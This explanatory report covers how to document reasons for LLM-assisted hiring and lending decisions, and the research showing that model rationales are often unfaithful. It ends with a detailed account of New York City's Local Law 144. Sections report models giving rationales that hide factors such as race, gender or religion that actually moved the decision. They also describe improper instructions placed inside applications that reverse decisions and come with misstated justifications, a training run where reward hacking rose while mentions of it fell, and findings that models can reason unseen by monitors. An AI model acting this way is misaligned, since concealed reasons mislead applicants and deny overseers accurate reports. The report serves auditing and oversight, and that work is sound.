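# Documenting reasons for LLM-assisted decisions when model rationales may be unfaithful

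## Recorded reasons and model rationales

Employers, lenders and public bodies use large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to written instructions, to screen applicants for jobs, loans or public services. An LLM can reply with a score and a few sentences justifying it, called a *rationale*. Laws in the United States and the European Union require many of these organisations to tell people why an application failed, or to keep records about the tools they use, and a ready-made rationale is a tempting way to comply. Most of these duties fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, rather than the *provider*, which supplies the system and is usually a different company.

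### An invented case

Suppose a logistics firm is hiring a team leader. Its model scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and the firm rejects anyone below 60. One applicant scores 54, and the model's rationale is that the applicant lacks supervisory experience. A recruiter finds no supervisory post on the résumé and records the rationale as the reason for the rejection.

An auditor then edits the résumé. Adding only supervisory experience raises the score by one point, to 55. Removing only a two-year employment gap from the original résumé raises it by nine points, to 63, though the rationale never mentions the gap. The applicant needed six more points for an interview, so of the two changes, only removing the gap would have been enough. An applicant who believed the rationale could spend a year managing a team and be rejected again.

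The auditor uses a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one fact in the input, running the model again and checking whether the result changes. Changing only one fact can be difficult. To remove an employment gap, for instance, the auditor can extend the previous job by two years, which also adds two years of experience, or delete all the dates, which makes the résumé unusual. If both versions score near 63, the gap is the likely cause. If only the version with the extended job does, the cause may be the extra experience.

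*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an LLM can answer the same input differently on different runs, and that deleting a comma can change a result, so a single rerun proves little. If twenty runs on the unaltered résumé give scores from 52 to 56, the step to 55 is noise and the step to 63 probably isn't. The paper also calls tests that alter the input unreliable for judging a model's explanations of itself, partly because unnatural text can cause behaviour that ordinary text would not. That objection applies more to tests that blank out words than to a realistic résumé that differs in one fact. It also matters less when an applicant asks what lost her the interview, because she is asking about the result, whatever happened inside the model.

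### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

A rationale is *faithful* if it names the factors that affected the result. The firm's rationale omits the gap, which affected the result, and cites supervisory experience, which did not. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call the first error incompleteness and the second unsoundness. They list the facts in the input and define an explanation as complete if it credits every fact that has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if it credits only such facts.

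Fixing one failure does not fix the other. Removing the line about supervisory experience would leave the gap hidden, and adding a line about the gap would still leave the applicant reading about a shortcoming that made no difference. Omissions are harder to catch because a tester has to guess which factor is missing. In an example that Luo and colleagues take from earlier research, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job, still preferred the woman when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, and never gave gender as a reason.

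Supervisory experience changed the score by one point but did not change the pass-or-fail result. The firm acts on pass or fail, so that is the result it needs to explain, and "no effect" is accurate. In a process that ranks everyone and interviews the top ten, "no effect" could be wrong, because one point could determine who gets an interview.

A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The recruiter was reasonably convinced, because the job was to lead a team and the résumé did not show that the candidate had led one. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that plausibility varies with the reader, since a specialist may find flaws in a rationale that convinces a layperson. Expertise would not have helped here, because the statement about the résumé was true and the requirement was sensible.

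Consistency checks have the same limitation. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audit LLM résumé screening by testing whether the reported assessments and reasons agree with the résumé and with the permissions in force. They state that this check does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. The check is still useful, since decisions and justifications often diverged in their audit, but the rationale in the invented case would pass it.

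A rationale is *post hoc* if the model produced it after the decision was made. It can still be faithful, as it would be if the model scored the applicant 54 because of a two-year gap and then wrote that the gap was why the applicant got no interview. But the text alone doesn't show whether a post hoc rationale is faithful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) raises the same objection to decision records, which are whatever an organisation keeps to show how it reached a particular decision. Even if a record filled in afterwards is entirely accurate, nothing on the page distinguishes it from an excuse made up to fit the outcome.

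### Where the text comes from

A deployer can ask a model for a rationale before or after it answers, use the visible reasoning of a reasoning model, or have a second model explain a decision it did not make. The connection between the rationale and the result is different in each case.

The simplest way to prompt an LLM is to ask for a score and then for reasons. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on everything before it, so an explanation written after a score of 54 cannot have influenced that score. The two are connected because the same model read the same résumé and the explanation has to fit the score. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the model has no access to information about how it arrived at its answer; it generates the explanation by the same process as the score. Such explanations can still carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*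 (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help other models predict their behaviour.

A deployer can instead have the model reason in writing before it gives the score, which is known as chain of thought. A sentence about supervision could then lower the score, but it doesn't necessarily do so, because reasoning written before an answer can still be post hoc. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict small models' final answers from their internal activity just before the written reasoning began. The predictions were less accurate on a logic task where the written steps helped the models most.

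There is a way to measure how much work the written reasoning does. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare *p*, the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, with *q*, the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells it not to reason. Their "necessity" score is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

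and it lies near 0 when the answer survives without the reasoning and near 1 when it collapses. Suppose the model rejects the applicant with probability 0.90 after reasoning and 0.89 without. Necessity is then 0.05, and the model hardly needed the reasoning. If *q* were 0.10 instead, necessity would be 0.91. Even that figure applies to the reasoning as a whole. It would not single out the sentence about supervision, and it would not rule out a gap that influenced the score without appearing in the text.

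Reasoning models are LLMs that work through a problem in separate text before they reply. Deployers cannot file this text because the leading providers do not release it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the readable version, which is a summary, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return by default an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request.

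A filed summary can therefore misrepresent how the model reached the score in two ways. The raw reasoning may not reflect what produced the score, as with any chain of thought, and the summary may not reflect the raw reasoning. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a deployer that never sees the original cannot check this. The summary itself did not influence the score, because the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A firm that leaves the default setting in place has no readable reasoning to file.

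In the remaining arrangement, a second model explains a decision it did not make. Much of the research on this concerns lending, where a conventional statistical model estimates the risk of default and an LLM explains the outcome in prose. The explanation depends on what information the LLM receives. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the prompt includes the person's details, the predicted probability of a bad outcome, the decision threshold and the three factors with the largest SHAP values. A SHAP value is the amount by which one factor pushed one person's prediction above or below a baseline, and the baseline plus all the values equals the prediction. In a loan example from *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), the baseline is 0.4, low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1.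 The resulting risk is 0.8, and the loan is denied.

An LLM given those figures can base its explanation on them, but it may still misstate them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), LLMs almost always kept the right factors when they were given the ranking, but the lists they produced without it generally matched it poorly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) audits a case in which a small model said three factors raised the risk, although the figures in its prompt showed them lowering it.

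An accurate explanation can also mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines LLM explanations of denials made by a separate rule system. If the rules deny an applicant on two independent grounds and the explanation gives only one, an applicant who addresses that ground will be denied again, with no warning that there was another. The counterfactual test can mislead here too, because removing either ground alone doesn't change the denial, which makes each ground look irrelevant.

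An LLM may also write the reasons for a decision made by a person. For example, a recruiter might reject someone on instinct and ask a chatbot to draft the reason, with no figures for it to pass on. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a convincing LLM account of a human choice shows only that the model can write convincing accounts. Counting the account as an explanation requires separate evidence that it reflects what produced the choice.

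### Four things called "reasons"

Compliance work uses the word "reasons" for four kinds of material, and a firm can have plenty of one while lacking another.

Statistics about a tool describe its results across many people. If the firm's model passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the firm may have a discrimination problem, but those rates don't explain the rejected applicant's 54. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets out a method for auditing individual decisions. The method resets the details that stand in for a protected characteristic to a common baseline, scores the same candidate again and reports the shift in points.

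A general description of the criteria, such as that the tool weighs experience, skills and continuity of employment, would be just as true of the applicants who passed. Tajouri and colleagues call explanations of a whole system "global" and explanations of a single result "local".

The factors behind one person's result are local, meaning specific to that case. For example, a gap might lower one applicant's score by nine points. A rationale looks like this kind of reason, and readers will naturally treat it as one, so its faithfulness matters most when it is used to explain an individual result.

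Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. A justification is what the organisation would argue in court. In the invented case, the applicant failed because of a gap in employment. The firm might struggle to defend that reason, since people often leave work to raise children or recover from an illness. Lack of supervisory experience would be a respectable ground for turning down a team leader, and an LLM with a job description in its prompt will readily produce it, even though it is not why the applicant failed. Some writers hold that the law requires a justification as well as an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), for example, argues that an explanation alone is not enough under European credit-scoring rules.

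Brandes recounts the American rule that courts judge a public agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, which courts distrust as "post hoc rationalization". An agency that defended a rejection with a rationale an LLM generated afterwards would break this rule if the rationale named a ground nobody had relied on at the time.

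*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three US laws with different disclosure requirements. New York City's Local Law 144 requires statistics about a hiring tool and notice of its use. Federal credit law requires the factors behind a person's denial, and a Colorado statute taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires an explanation of the individual decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a description of the logic behind automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain individual decisions based on high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

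## How often model rationales omit what moved the decision

Any law that requires a reason for an individual decision raises the question of how often a model's rationale omits whatever decided the case. Researchers have measured this mainly with the counterfactual test. Their figures range from under 1% to 100% of the cases examined, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

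### Running a counterfactual test

Since a single rerun proves little, a proper test has five steps:

1. Fix everything except the factor under test, including the rest of the file, the prompt, the model version and its settings.
2. Write two versions of the file, one with the factor and one without it.
3. Run each version many times and keep every result and rationale.
4. Compare how often the two versions succeed.
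5. Read the rationales and count how many give the factor as a reason.

Step 4 gives the effect of a factor *c*:

effect(*c*) = *p*(favourable result with *c*) − *p*(favourable result without *c*)

If the system returns scores, mean scores take the place of the probabilities.

Suppose a lender wants to know whether the tone of an applicant's covering letter affects the model's decision. It prepares a formal version and a chatty version with the same financial details and runs each through the model 50 times. The model approves the formal version 41 times (82%) and the chatty one 29 times (58%), a difference of 24 percentage points. With only 50 runs of each version, the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

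The lender then reads the 21 rationales for denying the chatty version. Two of them, about 10 per cent, mention tone. This figure may slightly understate how often the rationales mention tone when it changed the decision. The model also denied the formal version nine times, so perhaps nine of the 21 denials would have happened whatever the tone. If both mentions were among the remaining 12, the rate would be 17 per cent.

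The same calculation can be done with real data from the GPT-3.5 nursing example. Luo and colleagues found that, over 100 runs, the model chose the first candidate 26 per cent of the time when that candidate was a man and 70 per cent of the time after they swapped the genders. The swap raised the rate by 44 percentage points, yet none of the model's rationales mentioned gender.

Researchers usually spread their runs over many files. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) run each file once with a given factor and once without it, then examine the files where the decision changed. Random variation flips decisions about equally in both directions, whereas a real influence flips more of them in one direction. If 150 of 2,500 loan applications succeed only with the factor and 60 succeed only without it, the measured effect on the approval rate is (150 − 60)/2,500,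 or 3.6 percentage points. McNemar's test then shows whether chance could easily produce an imbalance that large. This design finds patterns across applicants, but it can't identify which of the 150 were approved because of the factor, so it doesn't supply a reason for any one of them.

Once a deployer has tested a set of factors, it can work out the share of influential factors that its rationales leave out:

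share omitted = (influential factors that rationales rarely mention) ÷ (all influential factors)

Arcuschin and colleagues set the cut-off for "rarely" at 30 per cent of the responses in cases where the decision flipped. If a lender tests 12 factors, finds that five affect the decision and sees that rationales regularly mention three of those five, the share omitted is two-fifths. This calculation excludes the seven factors that had no effect, since citing one of them in a rationale is the opposite error.

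The definition of a mention matters as much as the cut-off. Arcuschin and colleagues count a rationale as mentioning a factor if it uses the factor as a reason or brings it up to dismiss it, but not if it merely repeats it from the file. A rationale stating that religion played no part would therefore count as mentioning religion, even if religion had changed the decision. That suits researchers looking for unmentioned influences. But a lender that sent the same sentence to an applicant would be making a false statement, so a deployer should count dismissals separately.

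### What an edited file cannot show

The test measures how the result changes when the input is edited, but not how the model computes that result. Two models could respond identically to an edit for different internal reasons, and an edit often changes more than one thing.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés about membership of an alumni network, naming either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. But colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this result alone could not show that the models were responding to race.

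The researchers then examined the models whose internals they could access. Using separate synthetic text, they found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked race. Shifting the activity along that direction to a neutral midpoint removed most of the gap. This is decent evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. Editing résumés could not have provided that evidence, and a deployer that uses a closed model over the internet cannot run this kind of test because it has no access to the model's internals.

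The test also can't detect an influence that nobody thought to test for. Arcuschin and colleagues had an LLM read 30 files from each dataset and propose factors to test. It found several that earlier researchers had missed, but it could have missed others.

### From planted hints to current models

The modern tests of written reasoning date from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues used questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Models sometimes gave those answers and justified them on other grounds. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

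Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the input test to reasoning models in 2025 by adding hints to questions. The models often followed a hint without crediting it. Luo and colleagues have since used the same measure on two small newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, with 2,000 factual multiple-choice questions, each containing a remark favouring one randomly chosen option. The measure uses only the questions where the remark switched the model to that option, and it adjusts for switches that would have happened by chance. The rate was 0.225 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma, where 1 would mean that the model always named the remark as a reason.

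Luo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The rates fell to 0.019 and zero. Scores improved on a second measure, which compares each factor's effect with how often explanations cite it, probably because the opinions now changed fewer answers. But when an opinion did change an answer, the explanation almost never cited it. Employers routinely include similar instructions in screening prompts, such as telling the model to disregard gender. Such an instruction may reduce the influence of gender but make any remaining influence harder to find in the rationales.

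Training can also make a model's written reasoning omit more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The concern was reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high training score without doing the task as intended. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent in relative terms over the run, while vocabulary associated with it fell by 61 per cent. The model did not mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

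Shortcuts in training tasks differ greatly from credit decisions, and one small run doesn't establish a general rate. But the run does show that pressure on what a model writes can reduce mentions of a behaviour without reducing the behaviour itself. A deployer can't see how its provider trained the model, and can't tell from rationales that omit a factor whether the model learned to avoid using it or only to avoid mentioning it.

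Visible reasoning also matters less if a model can do without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

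Scoring a résumé is a short task by comparison. A model with that much unwritten capacity can settle on a score without writing anything first, and what it does write may have little to do with the result. The same news report says recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester asks them to. They struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, but a hiring rationale is usually only a paragraph.

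### Hiring and lending decisions

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to signal race or gender. Given a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. In every model where these gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

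The researchers searched the rationales for keywords and had GPT-4o review them in every condition with a significant gap, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. The decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not mention that signal for any of them.

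None of the 63 rationales mentioned race, though the true mention rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Some of the 63 flips may have been random, in which case there was no influence of race to report. Every prompt in the study also told the models not to discriminate, which implied that race was not an acceptable reason. This makes the result less informative about rationales in general but more relevant to employers, whose prompts are likely to be similar.

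Arcuschin and colleagues extended this work to factors that nobody had chosen in advance. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on a hiring task with 1,336 inputs and a lending task with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each proposed factor, an LLM wrote paired versions of the input, and a second check discarded pairs that differed in unintended ways. The researchers tested only factors that the models did not routinely cite.

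In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, without mentioning these factors in their rationales. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job whose description did not mention any language. Some lending decisions also depended on factors that a compliance team might not think to check. Both Gemma models approved formally written applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. An applicant rejected partly for informal writing would receive a rationale about income and debt.

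In the most detailed example, adding one sentence about religious affiliation to a loan application shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. Among the responses where the decision flipped, 12.4 per cent gave religion as a reason. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the model gave rationales that are each plausible on their own. It denied one application because the debt-to-income ratio was too high and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio.

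The hiring task covered only one occupation, software engineering, and the LLM-written edits may have introduced differences that the check missed. The researchers also leave open whether each influence is improper, since a lender might defend some of them. But their method errs towards missing influences. In a test, it caught 85 per cent of the secret biases the researchers had planted in a model. The LLM that looked for mentions of an influence also tended to see them where human readers did not.

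### Rationales written after an improper instruction

Instructions can also influence a model's decision. In the first half of their audit, Roy and colleagues had four models score 210 résumés for 14 roles. In the second half, they tested the influence of instructions by adding an improper instruction about the outcome to some prompts, either from a user without the authority to give it or within the application itself. They compared each result with the model's ordinary assessment of the same résumé and looked for new problems in the justification, such as a qualification that changed from unmet to met although the résumé had not changed.

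In 2,191 comparisons, the ordinary decision differed from the one the instruction called for. The instruction reversed the decision in 93 of them, and all 93 had new justification problems. Of the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same, 8 (0.4 per cent) had new justification problems.

The 93 out of 93 result is less surprising than it looks. If the evidence stays the same and the instruction has no authority, almost any argument for the reversed decision has to misstate one or the other. The finding still matters for records, because someone who reads only the altered assessment may see a tidy account of a qualified candidate. In one of the researchers' examples, a rejection became a recommendation, with a new explanation of how the candidate met the requirement.

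The 0.4 per cent counts only problems that were absent from the ordinary assessment, so it misses flaws present in both versions. It also measures only consistency, so it misses rationales in which a true statement conceals an influence. For both reasons, it isn't an error rate for rationales.

The first study also tested for ordinary mistakes. The researchers removed required qualifications from résumés and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Detection rates for the removals ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A rationale based on MiniMax-M3's marks would often credit candidates with qualifications that their résumés no longer showed. A recruiter can catch this error by reading the résumé, but can't detect an omitted influence that way.

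### Unequal explanations of the same decision

A model may explain the same decision differently for different people. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgment. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, which produced 400 pairs of explanations. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it, so every rationale was post hoc.

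The explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words and a median of 13.5 words. They also differed in tone, hedging and reading level. The differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, but this is weak evidence of unfairness because Veldanda tested only whether the absolute size of each difference was above zero. That test counts any change as a gap, and replacing one white man's name with another's would probably also change the wording a little. Showing that one group gets worse explanations would require differences that point consistently in one direction, or a comparison with name swaps inside the same group.

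The gap in explanation length was 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, had no significant effect on the differences in style.

Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, then measured the distance between the two explanations to estimate how much an explanation depends on the outcome. Veldanda describes this distance as a rough proxy that cannot establish faithfulness. Apart from four technical failures, the models produced a justification for the opposite outcome in every case, from the same facts. A deployer that makes a decision first and then asks a model for reasons should therefore expect to get them whatever the decision was.

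### Simple cases and stronger models

One fair objection is that these experiments deliberately look for omissions. Most loan denials depend on income, debt and credit history, which models do cite. Arcuschin and colleagues found many influential factors that the models openly discussed, such as where a candidate lived or whether they had international experience. In the lending task, the screen for mentioned factors removed 97.0 per cent of the candidate factors for QwQ-32B. Other research has found that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour, which would be odd if the explanations were mostly invented.

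For a plain file with one glaring weakness, a rationale probably does include it. The 97 per cent figure needs careful reading, however, because the researchers discarded factors that routinely appeared in a model's rationales without first measuring their effects. Nobody knows how many of those factors moved a decision. Even a rationale that omitted nothing, by listing every line of the application, would mislead an applicant about what to change.

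Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the cases that end in a complaint. Luo and colleagues looked only at questions where a planted remark had changed a model's answer, and measured how well another model could predict the first model's answer to a related question. The second model did worse when it saw the explanation along with the answer than when it saw the answer alone. Explanations that are informative on average can therefore still mislead when something irrelevant changed the result.

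The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints and found reasoning models generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but that study tested only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion. But Veldanda notes that Lanham and colleagues often found larger models less faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a counterpart that lacks its reasoning training and found the same number of unmentioned influences in lending.

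Karvonen and Marks offer an explanation that fits most of these findings. On a hard problem, the model needs its written steps to reach an answer, so those steps have to contain the reasoning it used. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide without written steps and then produce a plausible justification. If that is right, better reasoning will improve rationales for difficult mathematics sooner than for hiring. The hiring and lending experiments on unmentioned bias used models from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may behave differently.

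Models of similar age also differ in how openly they mention factors that may have influenced a decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In lending decisions, it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Its rationales would give an auditor more information, but a factor the model calls irrelevant needs testing as much as one it leaves out.

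### A deployer's own error rate

None of these studies gives a deployer an error rate for its own system, and even a single experiment can yield more than one rate. In the religion experiment, 87.6 per cent of the loan responses where the decision flipped did not give religion as a reason. The net shift across all applications was 3.7 per cent, so the rationale omitted a decisive factor in roughly 3 applications out of 100. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could quote the lower one and a claimant's lawyer the higher one. Neither figure covers the other factors that may have influenced the same decisions.

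The studies support assuming, as a starting point, that if a prompt forbids a factor and it still affects the decision, the rationale will probably not mention it. Omissions are likely to be less common for ordinary factors, such as income or years of experience, but the experiments don't show how much less common.

The rate also depends on details of each deployment that no outside study will share, including prompt changes that an employer might routinely make. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, adding company information to the prompt increased the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. Three other models' gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, but returned when they asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

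Changing the model can make a true rationale false. Roy and colleagues estimated how much each model's score, out of 100, changed when they removed one piece of required evidence from a résumé for a backend software engineer:

| Model | Databases and SQL removed | Automated testing removed | Programming interfaces (REST) removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −19.6 | −3.7 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | +2.0 | −5.5 |
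| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −3.9 | +0.7 | −3.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | −7.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

The smaller figures may be noise. But if each model's rationale to a candidate cited a lack of automated testing as a reason for a lower score, these estimates suggest that the reason would be true for GPT-OSS-120B and false for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score rose slightly when the testing experience was removed.

The measured effect of a qualification also depends on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. Removing three required qualifications lowered all four models' scores for nearly every role. When asked for a yes or no instead, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted candidates less often for only 2 of the 14 roles. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for the software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted every version. An employer that measures effects on scores but reports yes-or-no decisions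 could overstate how much those qualifications counted.

A deployer therefore has to test its own system, with its own prompt, cut-off and typical files, and test again when any of these changes. If a factor shifts decisions by 3.7 percentage points, a manageable test of 2,500 paired files, or about 5,000 model runs, will produce roughly 92 more flips in one direction than in the other. A sample of 92 flips is enough to estimate how often rationales mention the factor to within about 10 percentage points either way. Even if all 92 rationales named the factor, the true omission rate could still be about 3 per cent.

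An LLM can read the rationales first, but people need to check a sample. In the validation by Arcuschin and colleagues, the best LLM readers agreed with human judgments 90 per cent of the time, and the one used in the main experiment agreed 84 per cent. If a deployer relied on such a reader and reported an omission rate of 5 per cent, that rate would be smaller than the measurement error.

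## New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers hiring software, requires statistics about a tool and advance notice of its use, but it gives a rejected applicant no right to a reason. An employer therefore does not break the law merely because its rationales omit factors that influenced its decisions. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

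### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a "simplified" output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A tool is covered only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion when screening applicants for a job or employees for promotion.

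DCWP's rule limits "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

If the logistics firm in the invented case were hiring in New York, the law would cover its model, because a score below 60 ends an application regardless of what else is in the file. The law would not cover a rival that used the same model but let its score count for 40 per cent of a shortlisting mark and a work test for 60 per cent. On the rule's wording, even a fifty-fifty split would be exempt. *Null Compliance* criticises this, since the same software can score an applicant at two employers and be subject to an audit at only one of them.

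DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) answers common questions about the law. The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final choice. It does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied for a specific position. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one, and employers only have to give the required notices to city residents. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure an audit exists.

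### A model that returns only a summary

Some recruiters ask an LLM to shorten a résumé to a paragraph without asking for a score. Whether the law covers this depends on what counts as "simplified output". DCWP's rule defines the term as a prediction or classification and gives scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as examples. The rule excludes the output of tools that translate or transcribe existing text, such as software that converts a résumé from a PDF.

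A summary is more than a transcription, because the model omits some of the text, but it isn't plainly a prediction. Whether the law covers a summary probably depends on what it says. "A strong fit for the role" is effectively a recommendation, and the rule gives an assessment of a candidate's fit as an example of a prediction. "An experienced supervisor" may be a tag, since the rule's examples of tags include assigning a skill or trait to a candidate. A summary that only lists employers, dates and certificates is hard to describe as any of these, so an employer would have a good argument that it falls outside the law.

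The law could be read to cover résumé summaries. It introduces its list of outputs with the word "including", which suggests that the list is open, and a summary that leaves out an applicant's only supervisory post can lead to a rejection just as a low score can. But the rule's definition is narrower than the law's, and neither the rule nor DCWP's published answers mention résumé summaries.

A summary that counts as simplified output must still meet the test of weight. It would do so if a recruiter decided from the summary alone, but might not if the recruiter also read the résumé. An auditor could still audit the tool without a score by comparing how often each group got an interview after recruiters read the summaries.

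When a tool gives a score with its rationale, the score already brings the tool within the definition, so these problems don't arise. If an employer hid the score and showed recruiters only the rationale, the tool might still fall within the definition, because a rationale ending "does not meet the requirements" sorts the applicant into a group.

### What the employer must produce

A covered employer has four things to produce:

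| Requirement | When | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit by an independent auditor | Within the year before use | Results for groups of applicants |
| Published summary of the audit, with the date the employer began using the tool | Before use | Results for groups of applicants |
| Notice that the employer will use the tool, naming the job qualifications and characteristics it will use | At least ten business days before use | Criteria for all applicants |
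| Type and source of the data collected, and the data retention policy | On the website, and within 30 days of a written request | Data about applicants in general |

The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit normally uses data from real applications. Employers can pool their data, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. If the real data is too limited for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data but must explain why.

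An employer can post the notice in the careers section of its website without referring to a particular position. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, though the rule states that employers don't have to provide one.

None of these requirements gives a rejected applicant a reason. The audit, the summary and the notice must all exist before the tool assesses her, so they cannot include its assessment of her résumé. She can get the information about data after a rejection, but it would only be something like "résumés submitted through our careers site". The rule requires an employer to give a candidate an explanation only when it refuses to disclose that information on legal grounds. The logistics firm could comply in full, and the applicant who scored 54 would know what the model was supposed to assess and how various groups had fared, but not why she failed.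 Some other hiring laws do require reasons.

### The impact ratio

The main statistic in the audit is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects people, the formula is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

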